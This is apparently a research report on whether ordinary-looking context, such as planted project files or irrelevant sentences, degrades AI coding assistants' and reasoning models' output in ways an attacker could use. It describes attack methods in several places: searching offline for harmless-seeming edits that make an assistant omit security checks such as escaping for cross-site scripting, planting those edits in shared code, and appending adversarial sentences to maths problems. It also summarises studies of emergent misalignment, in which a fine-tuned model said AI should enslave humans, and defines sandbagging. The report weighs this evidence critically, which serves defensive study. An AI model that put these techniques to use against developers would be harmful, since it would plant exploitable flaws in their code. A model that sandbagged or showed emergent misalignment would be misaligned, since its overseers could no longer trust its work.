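# Adversarial use of benign-seeming context to induce subtly flawed outputs

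## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce each answer from the text they are given. Part of that text is the user's request. The rest is context: project files, documents, stored notes, system prompts (standing instructions from the company that runs the product) and the results of searches and other tools. An attacker who controls some of the context may be able to steer the answer. In most known attacks of this kind, the attacker hides an instruction in the context. A narrower and less settled claim is that ordinary-looking text or code in the context can, without any hidden instruction, lower the quality of the model's work in ways that serve the attacker.

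Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that greets a visitor by name on a web page. The assistant also reads a file that someone else on the project changed last week. The function it writes runs and passes the developer's tests, but it doesn't convert special characters in the name into harmless text. A visitor who enters a script instead of a name can therefore get the page to run it, a weakness called cross-site scripting. According to the claim, the change to the other file caused the omission, and the assistant would have included the conversion if the file had stayed as it was. Yet the file contains no error and doesn't mention security. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a case much like this one, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from October 2024, left out the conversion after the researchers renamed an unrelated function in the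 surrounding code.

### How other people's code reaches the model

Developers rarely choose everything their coding assistant reads. Štorek and colleagues intercepted the network traffic between seven assistants (GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine) and the models behind them. All seven automatically added code from the file the developer was editing. All but Continue also added code from other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody drew on other projects as well. The assistants combined the snippets and the request into a single string of text, without marking who had written which part. The survey found no assistant that let the developer view, limit or log what it had gathered.

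*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) puts the same point in notation. D is the material the developer wrote, and U is the material from elsewhere. The model draws its output from π(· | D ∪ U), a probability distribution over possible completions given the two sets merged. In the merged set, a stranger's line has the same standing as the developer's unless some other mechanism distinguishes them.

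Part of the survey is now out of date. In VS Code, the Microsoft editor in which many people use Copilot, a debugging view shows the prompt and context behind each request, according to VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*, and GitHub lets customers bar Copilot from chosen files. More is also merged into each prompt than before. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven layers: system instructions, the user's customisations, the current message, the conversation so far, editor activity such as the open file, sources the user has attached, and tool outputs. A coding agent (a model with tools that reads, writes and runs code in a project) adds to the tool outputs as it repeatedly searches the project and reads what it finds. Every match from a text search enters the context even if the agent never opens the file, according to VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*,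 and the agent can also search other repositories on GitHub. The same page refers users to additional tools to find out who contributed to a file, so a patient developer can see what the model read but can't easily tell who wrote it.

### Four conditions

An outsider who can get text to the model has only an opportunity to attack. The claim holds only if the evidence meets four conditions, which this report calls effect, reliability, exploitability and deniability.

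Effect means that the context changes the quality of the work. Showing this takes a comparison, because an attacker's edit has to add flaws beyond those that already occur without an attacker. Munir and colleagues cite earlier work by Pearce and others in which roughly 40 percent of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios contained weaknesses, with no attacker present. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities as everyday, non-malicious prompts became less clear, less complete and less consistent.

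The claim requires reliability because an effect that appears only occasionally is of little use to someone with a plan. How much reliability an attacker needs depends on the target. A success rate of 1 percent may be enough for someone who wants a way into any one of a thousand projects, but someone after the login code of one particular company may get a single chance. For an attack to succeed, the assistant has to pick up the planted context, the model has to produce the flaw, and the developer has to accept it and ship it. With invented numbers, if the assistant picks up the context half the time, the model then errs 80 percent of the time, and the developer ships half of the flawed functions, the attacker succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of cases. Laboratory studies mostly measure how often the model errs once it has the context, and Munir and colleagues state that they did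 not measure the other two steps.

A flaw is exploitable if an attacker can use it. A function that returns the wrong answer for an empty list has a bug, but an attacker may be unable to use it. Štorek and colleagues count a bug when the code fails at least one functional test, and a vulnerability only when it passes every functional test but fails at least one security test. The vulnerability count is closer to what an attacker wants, because developers rewrite code that visibly breaks. But a vulnerability counted this way may not allow a working break-in, which also depends on where the function is used and what else protects it.

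The last condition, deniability, requires that the planted file look like ordinary work to a reviewer and that the flaw look like an ordinary mistake. A missing safety check suits the attacker better than a strange line of code, since people often forget checks. Insecure code is common even without an attack, which helps hide the attack and makes it harder for a researcher to show that the planted context had an effect.

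To support the claim, the same manipulation must meet all four conditions. Different experiments can each meet one of them without bringing the claim any closer to proof. An edit blatant enough to work every time may be noticed, and an edit that nobody would question may work once in a hundred attempts.

### Related attacks, and cases on the border

Benign-seeming context is material that contains no instruction to do harm and that a human reader would accept as ordinary. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides an explicit instruction in material the model reads. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attack in which a bug report on a public project contained hidden text telling the agent to fetch the user's private files and put them in its reply. The purpose of that text would be clear to anyone who found it.

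In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user asks for help building a fake bank page, the model refuses, and the user rewords or encodes the request until the model complies. In an attack that uses benign-seeming context, the user has asked for something harmless and is the victim. Munir and colleagues add that developers train models to refuse openly forbidden requests, but insecure code looks like any other code, so the model has no comparable cue to refuse.

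Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker might publish many code samples with weak encryption, hoping that a company will train a model on them and that the model will then suggest weak encryption to its users. The attacker needs some influence over the training data, which an attack through context does not require. The two attacks can be combined, though, because poisoning can teach a model to behave badly when its input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, which may look innocent.

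Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The term describes a model's behavior rather than the method an attacker uses to influence it. For example, a model would be sandbagging if it deliberately failed a test of dangerous knowledge so that its developer would not restrict it. The assistant in the web-page example may have done worse without intending to, and the finished function would look the same either way.

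Some cases fall between these categories. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests AI security agents against planted traps, arranges the traps on a spectrum from explicit redirection of the agent to manipulation of the evidence it finds. A Google DeepMind classification makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, one class of trap uses hidden instructions and another uses emotive or authoritative-sounding content to skew the agent's reasoning.

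Code comments that recommend an insecure shortcut fall near the middle. A reviewer might dismiss such a comment as a colleague's bad habit, but it is still an instruction to the model. Munir and colleagues tested a strong version on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 3 to 13 billion parameters, all small by the standards of late 2026. Each task was an unfinished web application with a comment requesting insecure behaviour, and between 77.4 and 92.3 percent of the completions contained a weakness of medium severity or worse. They class the attack as indirect prompt injection, and the label fits. The user's request also included an instruction to complete whatever the comments marked, so the models were largely doing what the user had asked. The result shows how readily these models follow a written instruction, but it doesn't show what they do without one.

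Distracting tasks raise the same difficulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mathematics problems, logic puzzles and coding exercises into prompts. These tasks are harmless in themselves, but each came with an instruction that pulled the model away from its real job, and the researchers regard the method as a distinct subclass of prompt injection. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, answered 89.2 percent of the questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, but fewer than 1 percent once the tasks were added. Ordinary prompt injections without such tasks also brought it below 1 percent, which suggests that the instruction contributes much of the effect.

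### How to read the numbers

The baseline rate is how often the model produces the flaw when nobody has manipulated the context. Ideally, a researcher measures it on the same tasks, with only the manipulation removed. Munir and colleagues compared 700 web-application tasks that carried an insecure instruction with 700 ordinary Python tasks without one, and they caution that the gap between the two rates reflects the kind of task as well as the instruction. Studies of distraction need a different precaution, because added text can change the right answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses distracting documents generated under the rule that the original answer must stay correct.

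A change from the baseline can appear as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. In the Oxford experiment, Granite-4.0-H-Micro went from 1.7 to 84.1 percent vulnerable outputs, a rise of 82.4 points and a 49-fold increase. StarCoder2-Instruct went from 5.1 to 88.6 percent, a slightly larger rise of 83.5 points but only a 17-fold increase. The two models had similar rates under attack, and the ratios differ because the baselines do. When flaws are rare, a ratio can also make a small change look large. An edit that moves the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 percent triples it, but 98.5 percent of the outputs are still sound.

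Scoring errors matter most when flaws are rare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is 2 percent, and a scanner catches 90 percent of real flaws but wrongly flags 5 percent of sound code, the measured rate is 6.7 percent and nearly three quarters of the reported flaws do not exist.

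The term "attack success rate" causes the most confusion. Researchers use it for both the share of single attempts that succeed and the share of tasks for which a search through many variations eventually finds a success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that gave one method a single response per request and the other 392. At a success rate of 1 percent per try, 392 tries produce at least one success 98 percent of the time.

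A hypothetical example shows the gap for context attacks. Of 100 coding tasks, 60 are susceptible, meaning that a random harmless-looking edit to the context has a 2 percent chance of producing the flaw. In the other 40, no edit produces it.

| Edits tried per task | Tasks with at least one success, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 38 |
| 200 | 59 |

The same model and the same edits thus yield a success rate of about 1 percent or 59 percent. Denominators also vary. Štorek and colleagues count only the tasks the model got right before the attack, so if a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks and the attack makes it fail 25 of those 50, the success rate is 50 percent.

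A search also needs a control that gets the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small, old Meta model, without a jailbreak. They drew 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output highly random, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for its best jailbreak on that model, though it used a different scorer.

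The search figure still matters, because an attacker who can rebuild the victim's setup can fail in private as often as necessary and then plant only the edit that worked. Štorek and colleagues assume such an attacker, and their searches took on average between 20 and about 5,900 queries, depending on the model and the task. The assistants' low sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, helps the attacker. Where the researchers could recover it, it was between 0 and 0.2, so an identical prompt gives much the same answer each time. But the victim's prompt will seldom be identical, because it includes whatever other files the assistant gathered that day, and Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that an edit found in one context may not work in another. For this kind of attacker, the figure to look for is therefore a third one, the share of victims' requests on which an edit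 chosen in advance still works.

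## Theory: why text unrelated to the task can change the quality of the work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the whole prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. No separate step removes irrelevant text, so the model has to learn in training which parts of a prompt bear on the request, and it learns this imperfectly.

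*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how a single random word affects a model's output. When the word was placed before a factual question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, the model became more likely to give that word as the answer. Words that start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 can become 10 to 100 times more likely once they have appeared in the context, though a hundredfold rise from 1 in 100,000 will seldom change an answer. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment and found it in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

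### Inferring what kind of document this is

Earlier text usually carries information about what follows. A page that begins as a biography tends to continue as one, so a model trained to predict text does better if it uses that context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds on this observation to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after one line stating that Einstein was German and another that Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes a line about Marie Curie with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that exercise.

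In the theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that governs it from beginning to end. To predict the next word well, the model has to work out the concept from the text so far. It treats a prompt in the same way:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model thus averages the predictions of all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. If a wrong concept makes each example half as likely as the true concept does, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000. Xie and colleagues proved that the error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, provided the concepts differ enough to be distinguished from the examples.

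For code, the concept can be a convention: the habits of the project or author whose work the model seems to be continuing. With z standing for the convention, a simplified version of the equation gives the chance of a flaw:

P(flaw | task, context) = Σ_z P(z | task, context) × P(flaw | task, z)

Suppose there are two conventions, a careless one with a flaw rate of 60 percent and a careful one with a rate of 5 percent. (The numbers are invented.) If the context makes the careless convention 10 percent likely, the flaw rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5 percent. If an attacker's file raises that probability to 30 percent, the flaw rate becomes 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 21.5 percent. The request is the same in both cases. To have this effect, the file only has to be about four times as likely to occur in a careless project as in a careful one, and it need not mention security.

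Weak clues can add up. Six independent clues, each twice as likely in a careless project, would raise the probability of the careless convention from 10 to 88 percent and the flaw rate to 53 percent. Further clues would add little, because the flaw rate cannot pass 60 percent. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a similar S-shaped curve in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. As they showed the model more questions, up to 128, with answers typical of a certain personality, such as a psychopathic one, its own answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. Each additional example counted for less than independent evidence would, however. An attacker's small addition could therefore have almost no effect in one project and a large effect in another that is already near the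 steep part of the curve.

These results come from settings much simpler than a coding assistant. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes documents generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes with unobserved states, and a language model that has learned their statistics exactly. When they trained small models on artificial documents, in-context learning failed if the training data contained only one concept or if the prompt came from a concept the model had never met. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) states that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. In the original equation, the output depends on both the concept and the prompt itself, but the simplified formula lets the context act only through the convention, so it doesn't cover a model that copies a faulty line directly from a neighbouring file.

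### Rival explanations

Context could also do harm by distraction, drawing the model's attention or reasoning to the wrong material. Attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Niu and colleagues linked entrainment to between 3 and 10 percent of these heads, and with those heads switched off, the models answered much as they did without the distracting text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search from single tokens to whole sentences, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how far the same heads handle different kinds of fact. *Lost in the Noise* found that larger reasoning models attend disproportionately to distracting passages, especially when they answer wrongly. If distraction is the cause, the amount and position of the added text should matter more than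 any sign of carelessness in it, and the model should make ordinary mistakes as well as security mistakes.

Another possibility is that models handle equivalent inputs inconsistently. Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percent between orders, although the order carried no information about the task. An edit can exploit this inconsistency without meaning anything. Renaming an unrelated function, as Štorek and colleagues did, seems to be an example, since a neutral new name gives little reason to think the author is careless. But such edits should repair code about as often as they break it, so the attacker has to search for a harmful one.

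### Emergent misalignment

Training may also have tied certain subjects or formats to bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security weaknesses. The retrained model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when users in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, so the team suspects that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

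An attack through context would need roughly the opposite association, from something harmless in the files to insecure code. Security researchers have suggested that such an association may explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a harmless feature can trigger misalignment that standard tests can miss. Models trained on a mixture with only 5 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure examples.

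These results all involve retraining, but text in the prompt can sometimes produce the effect without it, depending on the model and on how the text is presented. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the original study did not find the effect with in-context learning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find it in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave the model eight pieces of harmful advice, either as example replies or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 broader questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1 percent with documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with example replies. When the researchers asked the model to continue the style of the documents, the rate reached 68 percent. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations.

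A planted project file usually reaches the model as a document, and text presented as a document had almost no effect in the experiment. It is less clear whether this holds for code completion, because there the user asks the model to continue a file, and the experiment measured answers to general questions rather than code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the Bayesian explanation of emergent misalignment, that the model infers a malicious author and writes accordingly. Before retraining each model on harmful data, they measured how close the test questions were to that data in the model's internal representations. Questions closer to the data later drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil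 character showed no such pattern. If the researchers are right, the bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the harmful data and fades as the resemblance weakens, so an attacker would need context that resembles that data.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

If a model infers that an author is generally careless, it should make more mistakes of every kind. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three recent agents, running on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent built a web application in a project that already held up to five finished ones, none of which it needed for the task. When the existing applications had vulnerabilities that could also occur in the new one, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4 points lower on average than in an empty project. When the vulnerabilities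 could not occur in the new application, the changes were small and inconsistent, even though the researchers had told the agents to follow the existing style.

The agents thus seem to pick up a specific habit, such as how this project handles file paths, rather than a general standard of care. The formula can account for this with a narrower z, but direct copying explains it equally well. In a second experiment on real C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues asked three agents why they had written their vulnerable code. In 76.5 percent of cases, the explanation cited another passage with a similar weakness. Such after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence of cause. The agents' reviews of their own work are more informative. When asked to review it, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, so most of these flaws did not come from ignorance.

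*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with distraction on tasks built from known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Adding one insecure example to the context raised the rate of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the correct safeguard was still there. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised it by 0.6 points, and 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised it by no more than 0.9. But moving the safeguard to the middle of the context lowered security by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points at 64,000, so a long context can still keep a model from following the code it should.

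These averages are evidence against distraction as the main cause, but they don't rule out fragility. If irrelevant edits broke 10 percent of tasks and repaired 9.4 percent, the average drop would still be 0.6 points, and an attacker could search for the edits that broke tasks and use only those. An attacker who relies on imitation, the other remaining explanation, doesn't need to search, but the planted file has to contain a flaw that a reviewer might find. An edit that exploits fragility can be free of flaws, but its effect may not carry over to the victim's prompt.

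### Why missing checks are the likely result

In the worked example, the flaw rate rose by 11 points because the 20-point shift towards the careless convention was multiplied by the 55-point gap between the two conventions' flaw rates. If there were no gap, the shift would not change the flaw rate. The gap is small for errors that crash a function on ordinary input, because careless and careful programmers both fix them. It is larger for missing security checks, because the program still works without them and careless projects can leave them out for years. The public code used to train a model therefore includes many working programs that lack these checks.

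Ordinary tests don't penalise the omission either, because they mostly confirm that a function handles the input it was written for. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the code that reads a GIF image's dimensions in libjpeg-turbo, an image library, without mentioning that a dimension might be zero. With four selections of context, the code passed every functional test, but an image of zero width triggered a division by zero in every run. A fifth selection included the check for zero dimensions from the library's reader for another format. The model reproduced the check, and the code was secure every time.

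When the models saw only the file being edited, 56.9 percent of the results across all 145 tasks and six models worked, but only 12.6 percent were also secure. The tasks come from places where programmers had already made a security mistake, so results should be better on ordinary code. Coding agents can search the whole project, but they came across the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of runs. They searched for something functional, such as a file format, in 71 percent of their searches and for a security concept in 9 percent. An attacker who wants a security check left out may only need the model to keep overlooking it.

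### Direction, size and reliability

All of these explanations also allow context to improve the work. In the web-application experiment, secure neighbours raised the share of correct and secure results by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Niu and colleagues found that a sentence about the language of Russia helped a model complete a sentence about the language of Argentina. Without it, the model had finished the sentence with words such as "love" and "football".

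The theory also doesn't predict the size of an effect. Sun and colleagues found an average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code of 7.8 points for web applications and 35.4 points for the C and C++ projects, where GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91 to 42 percent. After seeing these results, they suggested that the second gap is larger because those tasks force the agent to rely on the surrounding code. Bigelow and colleagues could predict the point at which their model's behaviour would change, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, but only after fitting their equations to that model's answers on the same kind of question. Nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for a coding assistant in a real project. In the worked example, any flaw rate between 5 and 60 percent matches some probability of the careless convention, so an attacker cannot use the formula to predict how often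 a planted file will work.

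## Experiments with irrelevant text in reasoning tasks

Researchers first tested irrelevant text on school mathematics problems, because each problem has one right answer and they can add a sentence without changing it. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) reports two findings from 2023: Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences substantially lowered models' accuracy on such problems, and Yoran and colleagues found that irrelevant search results could mislead models answering questions from documents. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024). When they added a plausible but irrelevant statement to each problem, accuracy dropped by as much as 65 percent. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent.

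### Ambiguous additions

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which gives those figures, repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its modified problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements, of which 945 were usable. With these added, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then assessed whether a reasonable solver might use each statement in the calculation and classified only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

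In a problem about basketball scores, one of the rejected statements said that a review had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. A careful person would probably take that into account too. A statement that passed mentioned unpaid leave a worker had taken in a month before the one in the question.

The GPT-4o version was current when Apple published its study, so progress in the models can't explain why GPT-4o's losses disappeared. Much of the 2024 effect probably came from unclear problems. But with 117 problems, each one is worth 0.85 points, so a small effect could go unnoticed. A language model that filters the statements may also remove those that language models have trouble ignoring. Claude Opus 4.6, a second and more lenient judge, kept 36 percent of the statements, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026),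 in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, question a separate result from the Apple study, that accuracy falls on variants of the problems generated from templates.

If a statement would also mislead a careful person, an attack that uses it is ordinary misinformation. Its success doesn't show that irrelevant text lowers the quality of a model's work, although an attacker may not care whether the model's mistake was reasonable.

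Ambiguity may also explain part of the losses that Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) report in *†DAGGER*. They added an average of 2.7 details to each of a set of school problems in Bengali. These details included quantities belonging to other people, further properties of the same objects, and plans that were never carried out. Two small reasoning models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points. On one of the two problem sets, the larger model's score fell from 88.0 to 70.5 percent. Models without reasoning training lost up to 40.7 points.

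GPT-4.1 and a Bengali-speaking expert checked that the correct answer had not changed, and 3,685 of a possible 3,750 problems (98 percent) passed. In the English test, GPT-5.5 rejected 88 percent. The results probably differ because the checkers looked for different things. A statement can leave the correct answer unchanged and still lead a reasonable reader to a different one. The main Bengali test used only models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so its results may not apply to large models working in English.

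### Text that resembles the question

*GSM-Symbolic* and *†DAGGER* both use school mathematics. *Lost in the Noise* draws on 11 existing tests of four kinds: answering questions from retrieved documents, difficult reasoning, alignment (including whether answers show social bias), and using tools. The researchers tested seven reasoning models, all from 2025, on 2,766 examples under each of four conditions: no added text, a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, and a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

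| Model | No added text | Random document | Random conversation | Lookalike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
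| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model did worse with every kind of added text, and lookalike passages lowered scores the most. The paper's averages exaggerate the losses because they are harmonic means, which a single very low score pulls down sharply. The headline 80 percent drop is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of that model's 11 scores fell by 45 percent, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the arithmetic mean fell by 29 percent and the harmonic mean by 38 percent.

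The drop in scores also varied widely between tasks. Lookalike passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33 percent on a test that requires combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on a mathematics competition. In the document test, the model is supposed to rely on the text it receives, so a lookalike passage can act as false evidence, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. The kind of task explains only part of the variation, since gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, lost only 4.6 points on the same document test, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 34.6 points on the mathematics competition.

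The paper also concludes that random text is enough to make models misaligned. It cites large drops on the test of social bias, such as from 93.0 to 33.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but those drops came from the lookalike passages. With random documents, the same model scored 87 percent.

The researchers measured how similar in meaning each added text was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer added texts did not lead to longer outputs, which suggests that the models wrote more because they were checking the content for possible relevance, not because there was more text to process. In the Bengali experiment, the most harmful details also resembled the question, giving quantities of the same kind of object it asked about. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in code, where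 one insecure example did about ten times as much harm as the same amount of irrelevant code.

Irrelevant text that resembles the question is harder to prepare, because the attacker must guess the question in advance. A random document requires no such guess and can stay in a project or search index indefinitely.

### Longer reasoning and more tools

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which in principle lets it notice and ignore irrelevant passages. *Lost in the Noise* found that when distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The paper calls this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as a model uses more computation. This correlation doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the errors. A confusing passage could cause both, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help.

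The two Qwen 3 models in the Bengali experiment wrote 77 to 99 percent more text when the problems contained distractors, but their accuracy fell. They were still more accurate than the five models without reasoning training, most of which lost more points. The researchers capped each output at 7,168 tokens, so some of the longer attempts may have been cut off.

A cleaner comparison uses the same underlying model with and without reasoning training. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, using questions about images. They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, and human reviewers confirmed that the right answer had not changed. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning counterpart lost 4.0. Another base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models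 derived from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8.

Some of these differences are only a dozen or so questions, but they are in the same direction in all six pairs. Blur and other visual damage, by contrast, affected the base and reasoning versions about equally. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made these models more likely to use irrelevant details without worsening their visual perception. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, was among the less affected, and its score fell from 81.6 to 78.1 percent.

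*Lost in the Noise* also tested models with tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores when no distractors were present but lowered them when distractors were added. The paper suggests that an early misreading carries over into later steps and leads the agent to fetch more irrelevant material. Coding agents work in a similar loop, although this experiment did not include any.

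### Sentences chosen by search

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) selected text according to whether it had made a model fail, which none of the experiments above did. They used an automated search, named CatAttack, to look for sentences that an attacker could append to any mathematics problem to make a reasoning model answer it wrongly. Searching on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without built-in reasoning, and then tried the results on DeepSeek-R1.

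DeepSeek V3 had solved 1,618 of the problems without added text. For 574 of these (35 percent), the search found an addition that led to a wrong answer, with up to 20 attempts per problem. Of those 574 additions, 114 (about 20 percent) also misled R1. When the researchers checked the cases by hand, only 60 percent of the modified problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80 percent of those. If these shares apply to all 114 cases, about 55 were real successes, or 3.4 percent of the 1,618 problems.

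The researchers then picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem and tested them on a sample of 225 problems. They report that the sentences tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. But the higher rate includes every problem where any of the three sentences produced an error, so the attack had three tries at each problem. Even with no attack, a model with an error rate of 1.5 percent would make at least one error in three independent tries 4.4 percent of the time. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the reported rate rose from about 2.8 to 8.0 percent, while three independent tries with no attack would give 8.2 percent.

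In practice, errors cluster on difficult problems, so extra tries would probably add somewhat fewer errors than this calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that the baselines are averages per run, as they appear to be. Even so, the threefold increase is weak evidence that the sentences themselves had any effect.

The results for single sentences allow a fairer comparison. The three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. On 225 problems, doubling a 1.5 percent error rate means three or four more wrong answers. According to the paper's abstract, a piece of unrelated trivia more than doubled errors, but the detailed results show no increase for that sentence on R1 and a 1.24-fold increase on the smaller model. The sentence that raised R1's error rate most was not really irrelevant, because it hinted at a wrong numerical answer.

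Longer outputs were far more common than wrong ones. R1's response grew to more than 1.5 times its original length in 28.0 percent of cases and to more than four times in 4.8 percent. The figures for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, were 26.4 and 1.3 percent. Response length also varies between runs of an unchanged problem, so some of this growth is due to chance.

A 2025 conference version of the paper covered more models, including Qwen 3 and Phi-4, and found error increases of up to 700 percent, according to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*. How much this matters depends on the baseline error rate. No independent team appears to have repeated the attack on models from 2026.

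### Distracting tasks that carry an instruction

Much larger losses occurred in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but their distracting tasks came with an instruction, so they don't meet the definition of benign-seeming context. The results still show how differently DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, can respond to the same text. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the range across five kinds of distracting task.

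| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, clean | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, distracted | DeepSeek-R1, clean | DeepSeek-R1, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 99.0 | 84.9–89.9 | 89.2 | below 1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 98.0 | 69.2–95.7 | 96.1 | below 1 to 3.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 93.1 | 85.2–91.4 | 88.0 | 8.1–44.5 |
| Using tools (BFCL V3) | 55.3 | 52.5–53.7 | 49.8 | 9.2–44.2 |
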